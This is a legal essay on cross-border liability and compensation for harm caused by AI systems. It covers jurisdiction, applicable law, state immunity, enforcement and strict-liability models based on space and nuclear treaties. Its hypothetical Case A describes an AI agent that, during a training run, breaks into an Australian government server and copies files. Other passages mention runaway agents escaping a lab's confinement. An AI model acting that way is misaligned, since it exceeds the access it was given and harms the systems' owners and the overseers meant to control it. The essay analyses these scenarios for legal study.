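In Britain, the United States and many other common-law countries, a court that has jurisdiction over the defendant can still decline the case because a court elsewhere is more suitable. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, the Indian government sued the US parent company in New York, arguing that India's courts could not cope with the litigation. But in 1986 the judge sent the case to India, on condition that Union Carbide accept the Indian courts' jurisdiction. The company settled in 1989 for $470 million.

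The UK Supreme Court let Zambian villagers continue their claim against Vedanta in England, although it thought Zambia was the natural place for a trial about a Zambian mine. It did so because the villagers probably could not have found and paid for lawyers able to run so large a case in Zambia. Patients from a poor country could use the same argument in Case C, but they would need evidence about lawyers and funding, since a general complaint that another country's courts are slow will rarely persuade a judge.

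Australian courts decline a case only if Australia is a clearly inappropriate place for it, so OpenAI would struggle to move a claim about the Medicare site to California. EU courts generally can't decline on this ground to hear a claim against a company based in their own country.

Companies try to use their terms of service to settle in advance which court will hear a claim, as Meta did. The petitioners in Kenya answered that their case was about constitutional rights, and that other people's use of Facebook had caused the harm. In Case C the patients used the chatbot themselves, so the health firm would have a better argument that the patients agreed to sue in its home courts. But EU law generally prevents a business from using its standard terms to stop consumers from suing at home. Services Australia did not have to accept any terms before OpenAI's agent entered its server.

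### Whose law decides the claim

A court that hears a case about a foreign injury often applies foreign law. Courts in the EU and Britain usually start with the law of the country where the damage occurred. For damage caused by a defective product, they normally start with the law of the country where the injured person lives, if the product was on sale there.

The EU's new product liability directive normally doesn't protect people harmed outside the EU, even if they sue in an EU court. Suppose the health firm in Case C is German and its chatbot harms patients in Kenya. They can sue in Germany, where the firm is based, but the German court would normally apply Kenyan law. The patients then couldn't rely on the directive's presumptions about defects and causation, although patients in France harmed by the same mistake could.

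The choice of law can also decide a case before a court considers fault. In *Begum v Maran*, the widow of the Bangladeshi shipbreaker sued in England. Bangladeshi law gave her one year to sue, while English law would have given her three, and she had missed the one-year deadline. An English court can disregard that deadline if applying it would cause her undue hardship, but the Court of Appeal left open whether it would.

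An AI agent could make this step much harder. If it corrupts a shared database and hospitals in twelve countries then give patients the wrong doses, a court might have to apply the laws of all twelve countries to the same mistake.

### The end of international law claims in US courts

Some claimants try to avoid national law by suing for a breach of international law. For decades US federal courts were the main place to try this. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets them hear a foreigner's claim for a wrong "committed in violation of the law of nations". Congress probably had piracy and attacks on ambassadors in mind, but in 1980 a federal appeals court allowed a claim over torture in Paraguay. Claims against companies followed. In *Sosa* (2004) the Supreme Court said judges could recognise a few modern claims if the international rule was clear and widely accepted.

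The Court then narrowed that opening case by case, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Closes the Door on the Alien Tort Statute* (2026) describes:

- *Kiobel* (2013). Nigerians accused Shell's parent companies of helping Nigerian forces to attack protesters. The Court held that the statute gave no claim for violations that happened abroad.
- *Jesner* (2018). Victims of attacks in Israel and the Palestinian territories accused Jordan's Arab Bank of handling money for the attackers. The Court ruled out claims against foreign companies.
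- *Nestlé* (2021). Six Malians said that traffickers had forced them, as children, to work on Ivorian cocoa farms. The Court held that general business decisions at a US headquarters did not connect the abuse closely enough with the United States.

To succeed after 2021, a claimant had to sue an American company over something substantial and specific it had done in the United States. Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999, seemed to have such a case. They alleged that Cisco, the California networking company, had won contracts for China's "Golden Shield" surveillance system by promising to help suppress the movement, and that its engineers in the United States had then designed tools that identified Falun Gong members from their internet activity. They said Chinese officials used the results to find, detain and torture people.

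In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed the claims under the statute by six votes to three in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), without deciding whether the allegations were true. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that judges may not create new rights to sue for violations of international law, because that is Congress's job and because such cases always affect foreign policy. The Court left open only claims for the kinds of wrong familiar in 1789, such as piracy.

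One claimant had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which allows claims against an individual who "subjects" someone to torture under a foreign state's authority. The Court held by eight votes to one that the Act does not cover people who merely aid torture, though someone who orders it may still be liable.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, accused the majority of overruling *Sosa* without admitting it. The majority's point about foreign policy is somewhat persuasive, since a court could not have found Cisco liable without finding that Chinese officials had tortured people. But the majority also treated the 1991 Act as a reason not to allow other claims, whereas a congressional report cited by Transnational Litigation Blog states that the older statute should "remain intact" for such claims.

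The Court noted that it had never itself created a claim under the statute, but it also acknowledged that many companies had paid large settlements. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* (2026) describes the cases as costly to defend whatever their merits. That expense gave claimants bargaining power, most of which they have now lost.

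The people worst affected are those whom a foreign government persecutes with American technology. If a US company knowingly sells a face-recognition model to a police force that tortures the people it identifies, the victims can no longer use the 1789 statute. They could still sue under the law of the country where the torture took place, or under the US trafficking statute if the abuse involved forced labour. The patients in Case C are unaffected, because careless medical advice was never a violation of the law of nations.

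### Regulators and the Clearview decision

A regulator can act without waiting for a victim to sue, but it needs a law that covers the foreign company. Clearview AI, a US company, collects photographs of faces from the public internet and lets its customers search them for a match. Britain's data protection regulator fined it £7.5 million in 2022. Clearview won its appeal to a first tribunal, which reasoned that the company's customers were foreign police and government agencies, and that UK data protection law does not govern their activities.

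The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025 in *ICO v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025). The law applies to a foreign company if its use of personal data is related to monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain. The tribunal held that monitoring does not require a human watcher, and that the law covers a company whose data processing is related to monitoring by somebody else. According to ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the law applied to the company even though it served foreign law enforcement.

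A&O Shearman's *Upper Tribunal finds in favour of ICO in appeal against First-tier Tribunal* explains that the tribunal accepted that foreign states are outside the law. The British regulator therefore cannot act against Clearview's police customers, but a private supplier does not share that protection. This seems right, because a company that builds a business on images of other people's faces is making a commercial decision, whoever buys the product.

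The first tribunal still has to consider whether Clearview broke the law. Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026) reports that Clearview obtained permission in December 2025 to go to the Court of Appeal over the question of the regulator's power.

The ruling would help a British regulator act against a foreign AI company that profiles people in Britain. It would help little in a British version of Case A, because an agent that searches a government server for spending figures is not monitoring anyone's behaviour.

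### Where does a hack take place?

State immunity can block claims against foreign states. It does not usually protect a state's commercial dealings, and many countries make a further exception for death, personal injury or property damage caused by an act on their own territory. Legislators wrote that exception mainly with traffic accidents in mind, and English judges have had to decide whether it covers hacking.

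Saeed Shehabi and Moosa Mohammed, Bahraini dissidents living in Britain, alleged that Bahrain had infected their laptops with FinSpy spyware in 2011 and that discovering this had caused them psychiatric injury. Bahrain argued that anything its agents did took place outside Britain. The High Court rejected this argument in 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in October 2024. Both courts treated interference with a computer in Britain as an act in Britain, even if the person responsible was abroad. They also accepted that psychiatric injury is personal injury.

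The High Court had reached the same conclusion in 2022 in the case of Ghanem Al-Masarir, a Saudi satirist in London whose phones were infected with Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Saudi Arabia lost its chance to appeal when it failed to provide security for costs. In January 2026 the High Court ordered Saudi Arabia to pay Al-Masarir just over £3 million.

US courts have taken the opposite approach. An Ethiopian-born American in Maryland, who sued under the name Kidane, accused Ethiopia of putting FinSpy spyware on his home computer. In 2017 a federal appeals court in Washington held that Ethiopia was immune because it had planned the attack and sent the spyware from abroad, and a state loses immunity only if the whole wrong takes place in the United States. Under that rule, a state could lose its immunity for sending a burglar to Maryland but keep it if it emailed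 spyware there from abroad. The English approach makes more sense because the victim, the computer and the injury are all in the same country.

If a foreign intelligence agency runs an AI agent that switches off a ventilator in a London hospital, the interference should count as happening in London. If the agent is the state's instrument, this should hold even when the agency sent it to a server in Paris and it found its own way to London. No court has yet had to rule on whether such an unplanned route matters.

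However, Australia's version of the exception, like Britain's, applies only to death, personal injury or damage to tangible property. If a US government agency had run the agent in Case A, Australia could not have used the exception in its own courts, because the agent copied files and searched a server without injuring anyone or damaging equipment.

The gap is different in Case B, where the strike plainly killed people in the affected state. The International Court of Justice held in *Germany v Italy* (2012) that customary law still gives a state immunity for what its armed forces do on another state's territory during an armed conflict, even if they commit grave crimes. In 2022, Ukraine's Supreme Court refused Russia immunity in a case about a soldier's death, but most courts would probably follow the 2012 judgment.

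Immunity does not protect a state in its own courts, so the families could sue there, but they would face other obstacles. Relatives of the men killed in the Yemeni village of Khashamer, who also sued Germany over Ramstein, sued the United States in Washington and lost in 2017 because the judges regarded the strike as a political question. Germany's highest civil court ruled in 2016 that relatives of people killed at Kunduz could not claim damages, because the German law on officials' liability does not cover military operations abroad.

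### NSO and the supplier's claim to immunity

NSO Group sells the spyware Pegasus to governments. In 2019, WhatsApp sued NSO in California over an attack on about 1,400 users' devices. NSO argued that it should share its government customers' immunity because it was acting as their agent, and said they used the spyware to fight crime and terrorism.

A federal appeals court rejected NSO's claim to a foreign state's immunity in 2021. It held that a US statute fully defines which entities can claim that immunity, and that a private company neither part of a state nor owned by one does not qualify, whatever its customers do with its product. The Supreme Court declined to hear NSO's appeal. The trial judge found NSO liable in December 2024, and in May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million, nearly all of it in punitive damages. That October, the judge cut the punitive damages to about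 $4 million but also ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp.

If the contractor in Case B had sold its targeting system to a foreign army, *NSO* suggests that the contractor could not rely on that army's immunity in an American court. In the original Case B, the contractor works for its own state, whose courts might allow it separate defences for military contractors.

WhatsApp could trace the attack through its own servers, and Meta could pay for more than five years of litigation. Most victims, such as a journalist whose phone Pegasus had infected, lack these advantages.

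### Collecting the money

A court's officers can seize assets only in their own country. If the health firm in Case C has no assets in the patients' country, the patients must ask a court in another country to enforce their judgment.

The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention makes judgments easier to enforce between its members, including Britain and the EU states, but it does not cover every judgment. When someone claims for a physical injury and the defendant neither accepted the court's power nor had a base in the court's country, the "act or omission directly causing" the harm generally has to have occurred in that country, and it is not enough that the victim was hurt there. The patients would argue that the act occurred on their phones, where the chatbot gave its advice, and the firm would argue that it occurred abroad, where the computers produced the advice. The reasoning of the English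 spyware cases favours the patients, but those cases concerned immunity, and a judge elsewhere might read the convention differently.

The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it, so each US state applies its own rules. California generally enforces foreign money judgments if the foreign court was fair and had jurisdiction over the defendant, but this law does not cover fines. Britain would therefore have great difficulty collecting its £7.5 million fine from Clearview in America, and Australia could have the same problem with penalties under its planned AI law. OpenAI has good reason to pay such penalties because it has staff and customers in Australia, but a small developer with no business there could ignore them.

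A large judgment may also lead to further litigation over its enforcement. An Ecuadorian court ordered Chevron to pay about $9.5 billion for oil pollution, but Chevron had no assets left in Ecuador, so the claimants tried to collect elsewhere. In 2014, a New York judge found that their American lawyer had obtained the judgment by fraud and barred them from enforcing it in the United States.

Even a state that has lost its immunity from a lawsuit is usually still immune from having its embassies, military equipment and other public property seized to enforce the judgment. Al-Masarir can enforce his award only against Saudi property in commercial use, unless Saudi Arabia agrees otherwise.

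### Could Australia take Case A to the International Court of Justice?

The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states, so Australia could not sue OpenAI there. It could sue only the United States, presumably for failing to exercise due diligence, and only if the United States consented.

A state can consent in advance to the International Court of Justice hearing almost any dispute, as Australia has. The United States has withdrawn its general consent, so Australia would need a treaty that sends disputes to the Court. The most relevant treaty that binds both countries is the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, but it allows disputes to go to the Court only if the states concerned agree. Australia would also struggle to show a breach. The convention requires its members to make intentional hacking a crime, which US law already does, and it has no rules on how a state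 should supervise a company's training runs.

Australia could file a case anyway and invite the United States to accept it. The Court takes no action on such a case unless the other state agrees. France agreed in 2003 to a case filed by the Republic of the Congo, but the United States has no obvious reason to do the same, so Australia realistically cannot bring Case A before the Court.

Even when both parties have consented, the Court won't decide a dispute if it would first have to rule on the conduct of a state that has not. This rule comes from the *Monetary Gold* case of 1954. Suppose the affected state in Case B sues the ally hosting the data centre for aiding or assisting the army's home state. The Court would have to decide whether the home state acted unlawfully, and if that state has not consented, the claim against the ally probably fails. The affected state would do better to argue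 that the ally breached a duty of its own, such as its duty to ensure respect for the Geneva Conventions, though the ally would say that this too requires the Court to judge the strike.

### The hurdles together

| Hurdle | Whom it mainly protects | Undecided for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Power over the defendant | Companies with no presence where the harm occurs | Whether a developer directs its activity at a place that only its agent chose |
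| A more suitable court | Companies whose victims live far away | Whether a chatbot's terms of service can send an injured patient to a foreign court |
| Applicable law | Companies whose victims live under weaker laws | Which law applies when one agent causes harm in many countries at once |
| State immunity | States, but not private suppliers such as NSO | Whether a state acts on foreign territory when its agent goes there unprompted |
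| Enforcement | Defendants with no assets where they lost | Whether a chatbot's harmful act occurs at the server or at the user's phone |
| Consent to the International Court of Justice | States that have not accepted its power | Whether any existing treaty lets the Court judge a failure to regulate AI |

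## Compensation without proof of wrongdoing

A claimant seeking compensation from a state under the rules described so far has to prove that the state did something wrong. Strict liability removes that requirement, so a defendant has to pay if its activity caused the harm, however careful it was. In many countries, for example, a company that uses explosives must pay if a blast cracks the walls of the house next door, even if its engineers followed every rule. The EU's product liability directive is a milder form of strict liability, because the claimant still has to prove a defect.

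Strict liability appeals to people who expect the control tests to fail for AI. Liability would depend only on whether the agent caused the harm and who has to pay for harm of that kind, even if nobody ordered the act and officials knew nothing about it. Supporters also like the incentive this creates. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out that liability gives companies a financial reason to look for dangers before release. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues that strict liability would shift risk from society to the companies that hope to make vast revenues.

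Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, links the belief that existing law is inadequate to "technological exceptionalism", the assumption that AI is uniquely disruptive. Ordinary negligence law may work well enough when a developer was careless, but strict liability matters most when harm occurs despite everyone's care. If a developer tested an agent for months and monitored it closely, and the agent still crippled a foreign port, the port would probably lose a negligence claim and have to bear the cost itself.

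### Liability for falling satellites

The best precedent is the *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972), or Space Liability Convention. If a satellite or rocket causes damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, every "launching state" is absolutely liable, which allows fewer excuses than ordinary strict liability. A launching state can reduce or escape its liability only if the claimant's side contributed to the damage intentionally or through gross negligence. For a collision in orbit, however, the claimant has to prove fault.

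A launching state is one that launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. If a Brazilian ministry pays an American company to launch a satellite from Florida and the satellite falls on a farm in Kenya, Kenya can claim the whole loss from either Brazil or the United States. Whichever pays can seek a share from the other. The United States cannot avoid liability by arguing that a private company carried out the launch, so Kenya does not have to show that the company's conduct is attributable to the United States.

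Governments bring these claims on behalf of victims, usually within a year of the damage. If negotiations fail, either government can have a claims commission set up, but the commission's decision is binding only if both governments have agreed to be bound by it.

The main test came in January 1978, when Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, fell out of orbit and scattered radioactive debris across northern Canada. Nobody was hurt, but the search and clean-up cost Canada almost C$14 million. Canada claimed about C$6 million of this, mainly for costs it would not otherwise have had. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without accepting liability. According to Orbital Radar's glossary entry *Liability Convention (1972)*, Canada's claim is still the only formal one under the convention.

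Getting any money from the Soviet Union during the Cold War was an achievement, and Canada never had to show that Soviet engineers had made a mistake. But Canada recovered less than a quarter of what it had spent. The convention covers death, injury, harm to health, and loss of or damage to property, and Canada argued that the debris had damaged its property by making land unfit for use. The settlement did not resolve whether the cost of searching for a danger counts if the danger has not yet harmed anything, and no tribunal has decided that question.

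An AI treaty could borrow the rules that a state pays for what private companies launch from its territory and that several states can each owe the full amount, but the conditions that make those rules workable would be harder to reproduce. Launches are visible from far away and there are only a few hundred a year, so a victim can usually find out whose satellite fell. A downloadable AI model can be copied by anyone in minutes, possibly without being noticed. Debris also falls at a particular place and time, whereas a chatbot might give millions of people slightly worse medical advice without any of them connecting it with their illness.

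### Nuclear accidents: one operator pays

Two treaties from the early 1960s, the Paris and Vienna Conventions, make the operator of a nuclear plant pay for an accident regardless of fault. Nobody else is liable to the victims, not even a supplier whose faulty valve caused the accident. Under this rule, called "channelling", victims know whom to sue, and they generally bring their claims in the country where the accident happened. In return, the operator may be able to limit its liability to a fixed amount, but it must have insurance or other funds to cover that amount.

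Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, compares this system with other compensation schemes to see what might suit AI. Under the Paris system, at least €700 million comes from the operator's insurance, €500 million from the state where the plant is, and €300 million from the member states together. Property damage claims generally expire after ten years, but many members allow thirty years for personal injury because radiation can take decades to make someone ill.

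Compulsory insurance is the feature most worth copying. An insurer that has to pay when agents escape has reason to check how a lab confines them, and victims of a small developer could be compensated even if the developer had few assets. Tran notes that insurers at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, have begun to cover some losses from AI. But insurers have little experience of serious AI accidents, so they would struggle to set premiums, and any cap might be far too low.

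Channelling is harder to copy because a reactor has one operator, while an AI product may depend on several companies. Tran doubts that small firms building on other companies' models could bear all the liability. The Joint Committee on Human Rights objects that British law lets powerful developers pass liability on to deployers, who are often less able to prevent harm. Channelling liability to developers would solve that problem but give the health firm in Case C less reason to test its chatbot. The developer would therefore need a right to recover money from a careless deployer.

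### The 2006 principles on allocating loss

The International Law Commission adopted principles in 2006 to accompany its 2001 articles on preventing harm. The principles are that states should ensure prompt and adequate compensation for people abroad who are harmed by hazardous activities. A state should make the operator liable without proof of fault, require it to have insurance where appropriate, and find more money if the operator's is not enough. The operator is whoever was in command or control of the activity when the accident happened. This test of control is much easier to meet than those in earlier sections. OpenAI plainly meets it in Case A, because it was running the agent.

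Under the principles, states should also give foreign victims remedies no worse than those available to victims at home. This rule would also work well for AI. A law based on it could give Kenyan patients of a German health firm protection comparable to that under the EU's product liability directive, which normally does not cover them.

Like the 2001 articles, however, the principles apply only to harm caused through physical consequences, so they probably do not cover Case A. They are also recommendations, and states have not turned them into a treaty.

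### Who would pay in Cases A and C?

If states adopted a launching-state rule for AI, the developer's home state, the deployer's home state and the state that hosts the computers would all be liable.

In Case A, Australia would claim against the United States. It would not have to show what US officials knew about runaway agents, or settle whether due diligence is binding in cyberspace. If OpenAI had run the agent in a Norwegian data centre, Norway would also be liable for the full amount, even if no Norwegian official had heard of the agent. Norway could then seek a share from the United States. The US government would probably want OpenAI to reimburse it for what it paid. US law already requires rocket launch companies to carry insurance that protects the government.

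Australia's difficulty would be proving damage. The agent injured nobody and is not known to have damaged any equipment, so Australia might get nothing under the 1972 definition. Australia could compare its investigation with Canada's search for debris, but Canada had radioactive material on its land. An AI treaty would have to expressly cover the cost of responding to an incident, as the 2006 principles do. If it did, and the investigation had cost A$2 million, the United States would owe Australia that amount.

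In Case C, the patients' government could claim all their losses from either company's home state, which could then seek a share from the other state. The patients would not have to prove that the chatbot was defective or work out which company had failed, but they would still have to prove that its advice caused their injuries. They would depend on their government to bring the claim, although the 1972 convention leaves victims free to sue in national courts instead.

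The nuclear rules and the 2006 principles would put the cost on companies instead:

| Rule | Who pays in Case A | Who pays in Case C |
|---|---|---|
| Launching state | The United States, or the host state if different | Either company's home state |
| Nuclear model, with the developer as operator | OpenAI and its insurer, up to any cap | The model company and its insurer, up to any cap |
| 2006 principles, extended to non-physical harm | OpenAI | Probably the health firm, because it ran the chatbot |

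The launching-state rule is fair in Case A, as long as it covers Australia's costs, because the United States was in a much better position to control the risk. The rule is harder to defend in Case C, because taxpayers in the model company's home state might have to pay for harm caused by a chatbot that a foreign firm designed and the patients' own government allowed on sale.

Downloaded models make this worse. A state that launches a satellite remains liable for it after the owner sells it to a foreign company. Under the same rule for AI, the developer's home state might have to pay for harm caused by thousands of modified copies that nobody there could monitor or switch off. The rule would work better if it covered only harm to outsiders, such as the owners of a server that an agent breaks into, and left customers to rely on product liability.

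### Making developers pay

States could also hold companies strictly liable in domestic courts, without a treaty. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, the US law professor Weil (2026) argues for three changes that would make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

US judges impose strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) proposes extending this to advanced AI because it poses a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. Courts usually ask whether an activity creates a serious risk of physical harm even when everyone takes care, and whether it is uncommon. Offering a chatbot probably wouldn't count as uncommon, since so many companies do it. Releasing an experimental agent onto the internet might,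 but if the agent copies files from a server, that is not clearly physical harm.

A bill introduced in Rhode Island in 2025 avoids these difficulties. It would make a developer liable if its AI system injures a non-user through conduct that would be a civil wrong if a human had done it. The bill would suit Case A much better than Case C, where the patients were users.

Ordinary damages, even under strict liability, do little to deter a disaster that no company could afford to pay for. A developer worth $50 billion can lose only $50 billion, even if its agent causes $5 trillion of damage. In *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Weil discusses using punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim. When a small accident reveals a risk of something much worse, the court would make the company pay for that risk too. *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) recommends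 larger punitive damages for uninsurable risks, together with strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for some uses.

Punitive damages would give companies a reason to take near misses seriously, but a court would have to estimate the damage from a catastrophe that never happened. They would also be hard to enforce across borders. The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention lets a country refuse to enforce the part of a foreign judgment that goes beyond actual loss, so a developer with no assets where it was sued might never pay the punitive part.

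The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee suggests in *Guardrails for growth* that Britain may need several measures together to close gaps in its law, such as inadequate liability and redress. These measures include a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm and a framework of digital rights with remedies. The duty's value to victims would depend on its wording. If developers only had to take reasonable steps, victims would still have to prove carelessness, whereas a duty to ensure that no harm occurs would be close to strict liability. The committee also acknowledges that US and Chinese companies, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. It has therefore asked for evidence on how Britain could use its G20 presidency in 2027 to secure a global convention on AI safety and security.

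A compensation fund could help people who cannot identify the company responsible. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the international vaccine programme COVAX set up a scheme for people in poorer countries who suffered serious side effects. Claimants did not have to prove fault, and a small charge on each dose paid for the scheme. Tran thinks similar funds could suit AI harms that are hard to trace, but objects to using public money to cover the losses of an industry that keeps its profits. A levy on AI companies would largely answer that objection. Tran finds public money easier to justify when the state is closely involved in the risky project or benefits directly from it.

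### Objections to strict liability

Companies and some lawyers worry that strict liability would hold back useful technology. The lawyer Kevin Frazier argued that different liability rules in each US state would stifle innovation and put small developers at a disadvantage, and he preferred a federal moratorium on state AI rules. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) warned that such a moratorium would leave a regulatory vacuum.

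The worry about innovation is partly justified, because a company does not collect all the benefits of its product. The basic reply, that a business that can't pay for the harm it causes is making other people subsidise it, is persuasive but incomplete. If a medical chatbot saves a hundred lives and causes one death, a company that must pay for the death and earns little from the survivors may withdraw it. The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Private companies were reluctant to build reactors, so in 1957 Congress limited the industry's liability and added government backing.

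But a government that relies on lawsuits instead of regulation would be inconsistent if it also opposed rules that let victims win. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, but experts doubt whether US law covers rogue agents. Europe has had a similar gap since the Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for liability rules there and a debate over who should answer for harm during testing.

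More seriously, the states that matter most may refuse to sign a treaty. The Soviet Union belonged to neither nuclear convention when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986. Fallout contaminated food across Europe, but the Soviet Union paid other countries nothing, and West Germany compensated its own farmers. With AI, the United States and China would expect to pay far more often than most countries, and Tran thinks their rivalry would make any agreement on liability difficult.

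The United States and China are also potential victims. The United States might want a claim against China if a Chinese agent shut down an American hospital. Being able to claim for such harm was part of the appeal of the space convention, whose members included the United States and the Soviet Union. But AI claims might be more common than satellite claims, which were always likely to be rare. A first treaty would have a better chance of being adopted if it covered only serious incidents, such as agents disabling hospitals or power stations.

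States would also want to know what counts as harm. Tran mentions an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. If a treaty covered damaged reputations, it might also have to cover political misinformation, lost jobs and biased decisions, and few governments would accept such open-ended liability. The space convention avoided this problem by listing the kinds of damage it covers. An AI treaty could list death, injury, damage to property or data, and the reasonable cost of dealing with an incident. Some people with real losses would get nothing, but fewer states would probably join a treaty with a wider definition.

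### Does any treaty already cover foreign victims?

No treaty in force gives people harmed by a foreign AI system a general right to compensation. The most obvious candidate, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, opened for signature in September 2024 and takes effect once five signatories, including three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. The United States signed it in 2024, but signing alone does not bind a state to its terms.

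The convention requires members to provide effective remedies for human rights violations involving AI, but only to the extent that their international obligations already do. The patients in Case C would therefore gain no new claim against either company's home state. The convention also has no court or individual complaints procedure. It excludes national defence, so it would not help the families in Case B. It exempts research on unreleased systems unless the testing could interfere with human rights, so it might cover OpenAI's training run, but Australia would still have no right to compensation under it.

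A UN working group has been negotiating a treaty on business and human rights since 2014. Its drafts would require states to make companies liable for human rights abuses and to let foreign victims sue in the company's home state. That could help the patients in Case C find a court, but the drafts do not impose strict liability in every case, so the patients might still have to prove fault.

Foreign victims can already have a treaty claim if an AI system causes an accident that an older treaty covers. If a navigation model steers a satellite into a village, the launching states must pay, whatever went wrong with the model. If an AI agent accidentally shuts down a reactor's cooling system, the nuclear conventions make the plant's operator pay victims in member countries. Because those conventions place all liability on the operator, the company whose agent caused the accident would normally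 owe the victims nothing.
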